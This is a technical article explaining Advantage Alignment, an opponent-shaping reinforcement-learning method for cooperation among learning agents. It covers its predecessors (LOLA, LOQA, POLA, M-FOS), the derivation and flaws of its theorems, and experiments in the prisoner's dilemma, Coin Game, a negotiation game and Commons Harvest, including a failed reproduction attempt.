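# Advantage Alignment: an opponent-shaping method for cooperation among learning agents

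## Why learning agents fail to cooperate, and the methods that came before

Advantage Alignment is a family of algorithms for training AI agents that interact with other learning agents. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute, introduced it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The agents pursue their own reward, but they learn to cooperate with partners that cooperate with them and to stop cooperating with partners that don't. "Alignment" here refers to aligning two agents' "advantages", a quantity in reinforcement learning, not to aligning AI with human values.

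Advantage Alignment is meant for social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), and several later papers use the same ones. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

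| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In this table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get −2 each instead of the −1 each would get if both cooperated.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each can respond to the other's earlier behaviour. A player using the famous tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each get −1 a round, and neither can gain by switching strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is getting a learning process to find the cooperative equilibrium.

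### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. In this game, it is either one of the four possible pairs of moves from the previous round or the start of the game. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so five probabilities of cooperating fully describe a player. Later rewards count for less, with each round's reward weighted γ times as much as the previous round's. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 for this game.

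The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent expects from that state onward. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the total it expects if it first takes action a. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much more reward the agent expects after taking action a than it expects on average in that state.

An agent is playing a partner that uses tit-for-tat and has just cooperated. If the agent cooperates from now on, it gets −1 each round, for a Q-value of −25. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 0, then −3 when the partner retaliates, then −1 in every later round, for a Q-value of −25.92. If it tosses a fair coin for this move only, its value is −25.46, so cooperating has an advantage of +0.46 and defecting −0.46.

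A *policy gradient* method uses advantages to change the policy. It adjusts the parameters θ₁ (the numbers that determine agent 1's policy, usually the weights of a neural network) in this direction:

∇V₁ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A₁(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) · ∇log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π₁ is the agent's policy, a is its own action, b is the other agent's action, and E is an average over many games. The formula means that each action becomes more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out.

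### Why naive learners defect

A naive learner follows this rule and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. If two naive learners start out equally likely to cooperate or defect in every state, neither agent's next move depends on the other's last move. Defecting then raises an agent's immediate payoff by 1 compared with cooperating and doesn't lower its later payoffs. In every state, defection therefore has an advantage of +0.5, and the gradient pushes both agents towards it.

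Whether an agent should cooperate depends on how strongly its partner reciprocates. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. A partner that tosses a coin has r = 0, and one that plays tit-for-tat has r = 1. Defecting gains the agent 1 immediately but loses it 2r in the next round, or 1.92r after discounting, so cooperating is better only when r is above about 0.52. Naive learners have little reason to become that reciprocal, because reciprocity in itself gains an agent nothing against a partner whose policy never changes. The benefit comes from what the partner would learn from it, and the naive update has no term for that.

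Experiments have produced the defection that the arithmetic predicts. Sandholm and Crites studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 1996 with Q-learning, in which agents estimate the long-term reward of each action and use those estimates to choose. Duque and colleagues cite this work as showing that naive learners tend to end in constant defection. Foerster and colleagues found the same with policy gradients: over 50 training runs, their naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for permanent mutual defection.

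An obvious remedy is to train every agent on the summed rewards of all agents. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it raises the total by 1 whatever the other player does. The agent therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally, even with a player who always defects. The defector then gets 0 a round while the agent gets −3. This may not matter if one designer controls all the agents, but it matters a great deal if strangers can join the game. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) note that unconditional cooperation is usually a dominated strategy, meaning some other strategy serves the agent better, and for that reason they left methods that can produce it out of their comparisons.

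### LOLA: differentiating through the other agent's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed to put the missing term into the update. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness or LOLA, began what researchers call opponent shaping: learning in a way that takes account of, and steers, how the other agents respond or learn. ("Opponent" is the field's word for any other agent, friendly or not.)

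A naive learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its value given both agents' present parameters. A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its value after the opponent has taken one more learning step. The agent has to imagine that step, and LOLA supplies it by treating the opponent as a naive learner with step size η:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

The important thing is that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. How the opponent will learn depends on how the agent plays, so the agent can change its play in order to change the lesson. Foerster and colleagues approximate the new objective for small steps as V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ and differentiate it with respect to θ₁. The agent then moves its parameters in this direction:

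∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much changes in the opponent's policy would help the agent, and the second derivative measures how the agent's parameters affect the opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains if the opponent cooperates more, and the opponent learns to cooperate more if the agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The second term therefore pushes r up.

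LOLA did much better than naive learning in this small game. With exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, against −1.98 for naive learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled play, they averaged −1.17. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount that the LOLA researchers were surprised to see the agents rediscover tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues put the share of tit-for-tat at 81% for exact LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning, though the second figure must rest on a loose measure, since an average of −1.98 leaves almost no room for cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reproduced the main result when they reran exact LOLA with the original payoffs, getting −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning.

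A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. An agent that switched from naive learning to LOLA therefore improved its score against both a naive partner (from −1.99 to −1.28) and a LOLA partner (from −1.54 to −1.04).

LOLA has considerable drawbacks, however. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, list three: the agent must know the opponent's learning rule, the second derivatives are very noisy when estimated from samples, and the update accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's learning. The basic version also needs the opponent's exact parameters, which a real adversary would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tested replacing these parameters with a model fitted to the opponent's observed moves. They used the Coin Game,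 where two agents collect coins on a small grid, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose points. LOLA agents with access to the parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those with the fitted model about 60%.

### Repairs and alternatives

Much of the later work tried to fix particular faults. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple game in which two LOLA agents each push ahead, expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off. Its method, SOS, combines LOLA with a more cautious rule that anticipates the opponent's learning step without trying to influence it. SOS provably converges to stable solutions when it starts near them, and still learns tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

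Two LOLA agents also each mistake the other for a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each correctly accounts for the other. COLA tolerates a wider range of learning rates than LOLA, and its total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is near the optimum, but it does not find tit-for-tat.

Zhao and colleagues found a more damaging problem. LOLA often falls back into constant defection when a neural network represents the policy. Two networks can behave identically and still receive different LOLA updates because their weights differ. Their method, POLA, limits how much each step changes the agent's behaviour rather than its weights. This made reciprocal cooperation much more reliable, but each update requires many inner optimisation steps.

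*Best Response Shaping* (2024), by some of the same researchers as Advantage Alignment, trains the agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best reply to the agent's current policy, instead of using imagined learning steps. In the Coin Game, full cooperation was the best reply to the resulting agents, but not to POLA agents.

M-FOS, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), addresses LOLA's short horizon by treating shaping as a separate game. In each move of this game, the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode. The opponent learns between episodes, and the agent's score is its total across all of them. The agent can therefore plan across many of the opponent's updates, without needing the derivative of the opponent's learning. M-FOS separates playing from shaping, and *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later simplified the design by combining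 the two in a single network.

With its longer horizon, M-FOS learned to extort naive learners, using a strategy in which the opponent does best by giving in but the extorter keeps most of the gains. In a rerun by Lee and colleagues, the M-FOS agent got about −0.48 a round, while the naive learner got about −2.17, less than it would have got from mutual defection. Opponent shaping is therefore a way to influence other learners, and whether it produces cooperation depends on who is shaping whom.

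### LOQA: shaping through the opponent's Q-values

The direct ancestor of Advantage Alignment is LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, dropped the attempt to simulate how the opponent's parameters change. They made an assumption about how the opponent *acts*: it chooses better actions more often, according to a softmax over its Q-values,

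π₂(b | s) ≈ exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where the sum runs over all the actions b′ open to the opponent. A softmax turns scores into probabilities, and a higher score gets a higher probability.

The opponent's Q-values depend on the agent's policy, because what the opponent can expect after a move depends on how the agent will respond. The agent can therefore influence the opponent's choices by changing its own policy. If the agent chooses its moves by coin toss, defection is worth 1 more than cooperation to the opponent, and the softmax gives a 73% chance of defection. If the agent switches to tit-for-tat, with γ at 0.96, defection becomes worth 0.92 less than cooperation, and the predicted chance of defection falls to 28%. Predicting this change doesn't require inspecting the opponent's network or differentiating through its learning.

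In the mathematics, the assumption adds one term to the ordinary policy gradient:

∇V₁ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A₁(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) · ( ∇log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here π̂₂ is the softmax model of the opponent. The second term is zero for a naive learner, which treats the opponent's policy as constant, but not for a LOQA agent, because π̂₂ depends on θ₁ through the Q-values. If an opponent's action turned out well for the agent, the agent shifts its own policy to make that action more rewarding for the opponent. It can estimate the whole expression from games already played, using only first derivatives.

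That makes LOQA much faster to train. Aghajohari and colleagues trained Coin Game agents in 2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for POLA. The agents earned about 0.3 a step with each other (unconditional cooperators earn 0.35) and lost only 0.05 a step to an opponent that always defects. The gap widened on larger grids. Every LOQA run met a strict standard for reciprocal cooperation on grids up to 6×6, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it beyond 3×3. The comparison probably favors LOQA a little, because the rival methods ran with their published settings on every grid size. Aghajohari and colleagues also report a policy close to tit-for-tat in the simpler prisoner's dilemma, but Lee and colleagues obtained it in only one of three runs with the published settings.

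LOQA cannot shape an opponent that does not act on something like Q-values, and it works only where agents choose from a finite list of actions. The agent also needs the opponent's Q-values or an estimate of them, and estimating them requires knowing what the opponent is rewarded for.

Advantage Alignment starts from LOQA's extra term and keeps the softmax assumption. Duque and colleagues work out the term analytically and arrive at a form in which a product of the two agents' advantages multiplies the agent's ordinary policy gradient. They also prove that this product appears in other forms in LOLA and LOQA.

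## The mathematics: how the update works and what is proved

Advantage Alignment assumes that the other agent learns to maximise its own expected return, and that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's Q-value and β is a positive number. With β near 0 the agent would choose almost at random, and with a very large β it would nearly always take the action with the highest Q-value. The formula is derived from the second assumption. It should work because of the first, since, as Duque and colleagues point out, an opponent that maximises its return has to change its behaviour when an agent changes the value of the opponent's actions.

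### Deriving the alignment term

The derivation starts from the term that LOQA adds to the policy gradient:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A₁(t) · ∇log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) ]

Here A₁(t) is short for A₁(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ), agent 1's advantage in round t, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to agent 1's parameters.

Under the second assumption, log π̂₂ equals β·Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) minus the logarithm of a normalising sum. That sum depends on the state but not on the opponent's actual move. Agent 1's advantages average zero in every state, so the sum drops out of the expectation and leaves

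β · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A₁(t) · ∇Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) ]

The agent influences Q₂ through its own later moves. The usual policy-gradient rule, applied to the opponent's return, gives

∇Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) = E[ Σ_{k>t} γ^(k−t) · A₂(k) · ∇log π₁(aₖ | sₖ) ]

(This leaves out the agent's simultaneous move in round t, although that also affects what the opponent gets.) Substituting it produces an average inside an average. Duque and colleagues estimate both from the same recorded games, as LOQA does. Collecting everything that multiplies the agent's move in round t then gives the alignment term:

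β · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( Σ_{k<t} A₁(k) ) · A₂(t) · ∇log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The published equation has different discount factors, multiplying each past advantage by γ^(t−k) and the whole product by γ^(t+1). But the outer sum weights round k by γᵏ, and the effect of round k on round t is weighted by γ^(t−k). These multiply to γᵗ, so the sum over past advantages should be undiscounted. The error appears to begin in the paper's appendix, where the time index changes from counting from the next round to counting from the start of the game, but the exponent stays the same.

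This matters less than it might seem, because LOQA's own update has no outer γᵗ. Without that factor, the corrected derivation gives a discounted past sum, and it matches the formula Duque and colleagues use for the modified advantage except for a single factor of γ, which β can absorb:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · ( Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k) ) · A₂(t)

The agent uses A* where an ordinary policy gradient would use A₁. Nothing else in the update changes.

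Duque and colleagues explain that their code uses yet another weighting. It adds up the past advantages without discounting and divides by 1 + t, which they say worked better in practice. The result is close to an average over the whole game, so the first round counts as much as the latest. In a discounted sum with γ at 0.9, a round 20 steps back would have a weight of only 0.12. The published settings for the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game nevertheless list a separate "Advantage Alignment discount factor" of 0.9, which does not appear in the 1/(1 + t) formula.

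β also changes its meaning between theory and practice. In the derivation it describes how the opponent chooses. In the experiments it is a tuned weight: 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3 in a negotiation game. It depends on the scale of the rewards too, since doubling every payoff doubles A₁ but quadruples the product of advantages.

### Four cases and two worked examples

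The sign of the alignment term depends on how the game has gone for the agent so far and on whether its current action is good or bad for the other agent. The last column lists Duque and colleagues' names for the four cases.

| Agent's past advantages | Other's present advantage | Effect on the action | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
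| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were +1 and +0.5. In the third round it cooperates, with an advantage of −1 for itself and +2 for the other agent. The discounted past sum is 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.26, so the alignment term is 0.9 × 1.26 × 2 ≈ 2.27 and A* is about +1.27. Advantage Alignment therefore makes cooperation more likely here, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would make it less likely. If the first two advantages had been −1 and −0.5, A* would be about −3.27, and the agent would learn to withhold cooperation faster than a naive learner.

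In this example, the discounted sum over the past must exceed 0.56 before cooperation gains anything, so a positive sum is not always enough. With the 1/(1 + t) weighting, the alignment term would be exactly +1, which only cancels the agent's own loss.

The same arithmetic shows how reciprocity can start from nothing. Take two players who toss coins in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with γ at 0.96 and β at 1. They average −1.5 a round, so mutual cooperation has an advantage of +0.5 for each, and mutual defection −0.5. A player who defects on a cooperator has +1.5, and the cooperator has −1.5. For a naive learner, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 whatever happened in the last round. With the alignment term, its average A* depends on that round:

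| Previous round | Average A* of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Agent defected, other cooperated | +0.88 |
| Both cooperated | −0.04 |
| Both defected | −0.96 |
| Agent cooperated, other defected | −1.88 |

The agent therefore learns to cooperate more readily after the other agent cooperates (+0.42 on average) than after the other agent defects (−1.42). With β below about 0.54, cooperation at first becomes less likely in both situations, but it declines less after the other agent has cooperated, so reciprocity still grows.

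The push to cooperate is strongest after the agent has taken advantage of a cooperator, so the order in the table differs slightly from that of tit-for-tat. This happens because that round went best for the agent, and the past sum does not depend on which player was responsible.

Advantages also measure reward relative to expectation. Once two agents cooperate in every round, each expects cooperation, so the advantages shrink to zero and the alignment term stops providing a learning signal. Aghajohari and colleagues saw a related problem with LOQA. After a while, the training games consisted almost entirely of cooperation, and the agents became less likely to retaliate.

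### The proximal and many-player versions

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far a single batch of games can move a policy. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min{ ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A }

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, an action with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. Proximal Advantage Alignment simply puts A* in place of A. Duque and colleagues tried both versions in their larger games. The plain one did better in the Coin Game and the negotiation game, and the proximal one in a seven-player harvesting game.

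With more than two players, agent i multiplies its past sum by the total of everyone else's present advantages:

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · ( Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · Aᵢ(k) ) · Σ_{j≠i} Aⱼ(t)

Using one past sum for the whole group, rather than one for each partner, keeps the computation simple but makes the reciprocity less selective. If six players treat the agent well and a seventh exploits it, the sum may still be positive, and the term then rewards actions that help all seven.

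### What the update saves, and what it costs

Advantage Alignment needs less computation than LOLA mainly because it does not differentiate through the opponent's learning. Aghajohari and colleagues note that differentiating through even a few learning steps takes a lot of time and memory, because a computer must work through the steps in order and store a large record of the calculation. Advantage Alignment instead multiplies two numbers and differentiates only the agent's own policy.

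Advantage Alignment also avoids a problem LOQA has with continuous actions, such as the size of a bid. For these actions, LOQA's softmax requires an integral over every action the opponent could have taken, which Duque and colleagues describe as intractable. The alignment term doesn't need this integral because the normalising sum has already dropped out.

As with LOQA, the agent has to know the opponent's rewards, which it uses to train a second critic, a network that estimates the opponent's values. A forum explainer, *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, points out that if every agent keeps a separate critic for every other, the number of critics grows with the square of the number of agents. In the laboratory, however, agents can share critics. A finished policy needs critics only if it keeps learning. Lee and colleagues note that an agent that keeps learning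 needs information about the opponent at every update.

### Is LOLA a form of Advantage Alignment?

In Theorem 1, Duque and colleagues write LOLA's extra term as a policy gradient weighted by products of the two agents' advantages. The idea is sound, but the proof has three faults.

The theorem assumes that the opponent's gradients ∇log π₂(b | s), one for each action in each state, form an orthonormal basis, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to each other. No policy can satisfy this, because the probabilities in a state add up to one, so the gradients there, weighted by those probabilities, add up to zero. For example, if the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the two gradients point in opposite directions.

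The proof also expands (a₀ + … + aₜ)(b₀ + … + bₜ) incorrectly, keeping only the terms aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ t. At t = 1, for example, this omits a₁b₁.

The proof's most serious fault is that it expands the wrong second derivative. LOLA multiplies ∂V₁/∂θ₂ by the mixed second derivative of V₂, which measures how the agent affects what the opponent learns. The proof instead multiplies ∂V₂/∂θ₂ by the mixed second derivative of V₁, which gives the term for look-ahead, the non-shaping rule that SOS blends with LOLA.

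Correcting these faults actually brings LOLA closer to Advantage Alignment. Consider the prisoner's dilemma with memory of one round, where the opponent has a separate probability of cooperating in each state. Pair the agent's move in round t with the opponent's move in round k. The second derivative of V₂ weights the pair by the opponent's advantage in whichever round is later, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ contributes the agent's advantage from the opponent's move in round k. The LOLA term becomes

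η · E[ Σₜ ( γᵗ · Σ_{k≤t} wₖA₁(k) · A₂(t) + Σ_{k>t} γᵏ · wₖA₁(k)A₂(k) ) · ∇log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here A₁(k) is an average over the agent's own possible moves, and wₖ is a positive weight, larger for states that occur often and where the opponent is undecided. The first part is the alignment term with the undiscounted past sum derived above, plus a contribution from the current round. The second part credits a move for leading to later rounds in which the two agents' advantages have the same sign. LOLA therefore contains Advantage Alignment in games of this kind, even though the formula in Theorem 1 is wrong. That formula pairs the agent's present and *later* advantages with the opponent's, which reverses the time order needed for reciprocity.

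Theorem 2, on LOQA, is better supported. Apart from the discount factors, LOQA's extra term is the alignment term with each past advantage multiplied by one minus the probability of the opponent's move in that round. If the opponent was 95% likely to make the move it made, that round's advantage counts for a twentieth of its full value. The factor arises because LOQA differentiates only the Q-value of the opponent's chosen move and treats the others as constants. It would disappear if LOQA differentiated the full softmax. Because the factor varies from round to round, the two methods can push a policy in different directions, although Duque and colleagues describe the difference as only a scalar term.

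### Does the update preserve Nash equilibria?

According to Theorem 3, if two agents are in a Nash equilibrium, the alignment term is zero and the update leaves them there. This is true when both play deterministically, because each agent then does what the other's critic predicts, so every advantage along the path of play is zero.

Permanent mutual defection is one of the equilibria the theorem covers, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. If two agents always defect, the alignment term does not change their policies, just as the ordinary gradient does not change the policies of two naive learners who always defect. The theorem also does not show that agents will reach an equilibrium, or return to one after a small disturbance.

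The proof fails when agents randomise. It relies on the fact that in equilibrium all the actions an agent actually uses are equally good for that agent, so its advantages are zero when averaged over the other agent's moves. But the update has to use advantages that depend on both agents' moves, because averaging over agent 1's moves hides whether agent 1's particular move was good for agent 2, and an alignment term built from such averages would be zero everywhere.

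Repeated Chicken is a counterexample. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. In Lee and colleagues' version, both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to toss a coin in every round, because swerving and going straight then earn a driver the same average of 2. But each driver's choice still affects the other, who averages 3.5 if the first driver swerves and 0.5 if the first goes straight, an advantage of +1.5 or −1.5.

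If the drivers remember the last round, these advantages don't cancel. Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1. After a round in which both swerved, the agent's past advantage is +1 and the average A* of swerving is about +1.2. After a round in which the agent swerved and the other went straight, that average is about −1.2. The update therefore moves the agents away from the equilibrium and towards reciprocity. This counts against the theorem, but it could help the agents, who would each earn 3 instead of 2 if they learned to swerve every time.

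### Why training may lean towards cooperation

None of the three theorems explains why training should end in cooperation when mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, offer an explanation based on errors in the critic. Let S be the agent's discounted past sum and b its average over many games. For two agents, A* then splits into three parts:

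A* = A₁ + βγb · A₂ + βγ(S − b) · A₂

The second part favours actions that help the other agent regardless of how that agent has behaved, and the third part adds reciprocity. If βγb equals 1, the first two parts sum to A₁ + A₂, the advantage an agent would use if it trained on summed rewards.

With a perfect critic, b is zero and the second part vanishes. During training, the critic learns from slightly outdated behaviour. If the policy is improving, the critic underestimates the agent's future rewards, so each round looks better than the critic predicted and b is positive. This biases the agents towards helping each other early in training, when they might otherwise settle into defection. The bias fades as the critic's estimates become more accurate. It may be weaker than the effect of full reward-summing. To match that effect with the β of 0.2 and discount factor of 0.9 used in the 2026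 experiments, b would have to reach about 5.6.

The argument depends on returns rising. If two players start by tossing coins and drift towards mutual defection, their payoffs fall from an average of −1.5 to −2 a round. A critic that lags behind this change overestimates their returns, so b is negative and the second part discourages helping the other agent. The critic's initial estimates also matter. They are usually near zero, and every payoff in this prisoner's dilemma is zero or negative, so the first rounds turn out worse than estimated. Adding 3 to every payoff would leave the players' incentives unchanged but make those first errors positive. Whether the early bias helps or hurts cooperation can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant added to the payoffs.

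## Experiments in games and simulations, and an attempt to reproduce them

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game, a negotiation game and a seven-player harvesting game. They trained each agent against current or earlier copies of itself (self-play), then froze its policy before testing it.

These tests can show whether self-play produced an agent that reciprocates and resists exploitation, but not whether an agent that is still learning would steer an independent learner towards cooperation, which is what opponent shaping is meant to do. Lee and colleagues ran such a test in the prisoner's dilemma on DUOS, their own learning rule. A naive learner that faced DUOS for 50 matches cooperated in 92.9% of rounds in the last match. When they replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the figure was 14.1%, so the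 cooperation came from the way DUOS changed its play over time. DUOS used this influence to exploit the learner, and itself cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds. Duque and colleagues made no such comparison for Advantage Alignment.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents used recurrent networks, whose memory let them respond to the whole history of a game. Each game lasted 16 rounds, with γ at 0.9. Across 10 training runs, the average probability of cooperating after each combination of moves came close to tit-for-tat. These averages are grouped only by the previous round's moves, so they would not show whether the agents defected near the end of a game, which players who can keep track of the rounds have reason to do.

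Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They wanted to enter Advantage Alignment in a tournament of opponent-shaping methods, and before running the checks they wrote down what each method had to achieve. The code that Duque and colleagues released covers the negotiation and harvesting games but not the prisoner's dilemma, and their paper doesn't give the payoffs. Lee and colleagues adapted the released code without success, then rebuilt the method on LOQA's code with the published settings. They trained three agents with the payoffs that LOLA, POLA and LOQA use and three with 1.5 added to every payoff. None of the six passed. LOQA itself passed in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Lee and colleagues left both methods out of the tournament.

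Six failures are unlikely to be bad luck. If the rebuilt method worked half the time, the chance of six failures in a row would be under 2%. The attempt therefore shows that the published description is not enough to get the result reliably. The original runs may still be correct, because the rebuild may differ from the original in some detail that matters. Lee and colleagues found such a case with Reciprocator, another method for encouraging cooperation, which failed in all eight runs with the formula in its paper and passed in all eight with its released code.

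The payoffs are one possible cause, since both the strength of the alignment term and its early bias depend on them. Adding 1.5 brings the average payoff of two players who choose by coin toss to zero, which should remove any initial bias against helping the other agent but doesn't create a bias towards helping. Lee and colleagues didn't try a larger addition. LOQA also did poorly, which suggests that part of the problem may lie in the shared code or a strict pass rule rather than in Advantage Alignment specifically.

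*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the method to language models, but that is a different training problem, so it can't show whether the result with small networks holds. The small-network result is best treated as unconfirmed until someone publishes working code for it.

### The Coin Game

Duque and colleagues tested agents in the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid. An agent gets 1 for any coin it collects and loses 3 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. Lee and colleagues use a penalty of 2 instead. Ten trained agents from each method played ten from every other method, for 50 episodes of 16 steps per pairing. The comparison also included agents that always cooperate, always defect or move at random.

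The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the unconditional cooperators, and the constant defectors could not exploit them. Overall they did about as well as LOQA. An agent could earn more against an unconditional cooperator by taking all of its coins, since that partner never retaliates. But self-play gives an agent little practice against such partners, and the alignment term rewards helping a partner after a good history whether or not the partner would retaliate.

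Training took 30 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Aghajohari and colleagues reported 2 hours for LOQA, and Duque and colleagues cite roughly 48 hours for Best Response Shaping. But LOQA's clearest advantage over earlier methods came on larger grids, which the Advantage Alignment experiments did not include.

Duque and colleagues also trained agents with one of the four sign cases (cooperative, empathetic, vengeful or spiteful) removed from the alignment term. They published the head-to-head scores but did not discuss which cases matter most. Removing a single case is a fairly weak test. The cooperative and empathetic cases both favour helpful actions after a good history, and they have much the same effect because the probabilities must add up to one. The vengeful and spiteful cases overlap in the same way after a bad history. Removing both cases for good histories, or both for bad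 ones, would show more clearly whether the agent needs to reward good treatment, punish bad treatment, or do both.

### The Negotiation Game

In the original Negotiation Game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide some items, without knowing how much the other values them, and get nothing if they never agree. Duque and colleagues made the values public, replaced the bargaining with one simultaneous proposal per round, and made every round pay something. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. An agent that values an item at v and asks for p, while the other asks for q, receives

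r = p · v / max(5, p + q)

where p and q lie between 0 and 5. Without the 5 in the denominator, two agents who each asked for 1 would do exactly as well as two who each asked for 5.

Suppose there are two items and each agent prefers a different one. A cooperator asks for 5 of the item it prefers and 1 of the other, while a defector asks for 5 of both. The rule then gives these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
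|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| **Defect** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

This game is a mild prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 0.33 and raises the other's by 1.67, so the gain is five times the loss, compared with twice the loss in the standard game. Without discounting, cooperating benefits an agent once it makes the partner 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return, compared with 50 points in the standard game.

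Ordinary PPO agents still failed to cooperate, and learned to ask for the maximum of everything. PPO agents trained on summed rewards cooperated with each other, but kept cooperating when ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and avoided exploitation by an agent that always defects. Avoiding exploitation makes little difference to the score in that last test, though. Against a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator averages 0.25 and another defector only 0.30.

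In a sample game, two Advantage Alignment agents began by defecting and gradually moved to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players who started that way would defect forever, so these agents had learned a more forgiving strategy. The update rule helps explain why they defected at first, since the alignment term is always zero in the first round because there are no past advantages to sum.

Training in this game was unstable, which tended to happen when an agent's proposals clustered near 5, though Duque and colleagues were not certain of the cause. They tested agents from the point in training where the return was highest, rather than the final agents. This favours the method in tests of how well its agents cooperate with each other, since a high return in self-play is almost the same as cooperation. It probably matters less for the exploitation test, because the selection did not use games against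 a constant defector. Someone using the method could not simply train for a fixed time and expect a cooperative agent.

### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest Open is a much larger test from the Melting Pot 2.0 suite of multi-agent games. Seven agents pick apples from six bushes and earn a reward of 1 for each apple. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are nearby, and it never grows back if there are none, so greedy picking can leave a bush permanently bare. Each agent sees only the pixels around it and can zap other agents to drive them off.

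During training, Duque and colleagues put five current copies of the agent and two earlier ones in each game. In the tests, five copies of the frozen policy played alongside two exploiters. The score is the average return of the five copies, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a baseline trained as an exploiter is meant to get 1. The table gives the scores for Advantage Alignment and three of its rivals in the two test scenarios.

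| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Actor-critic with prosocial rewards | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

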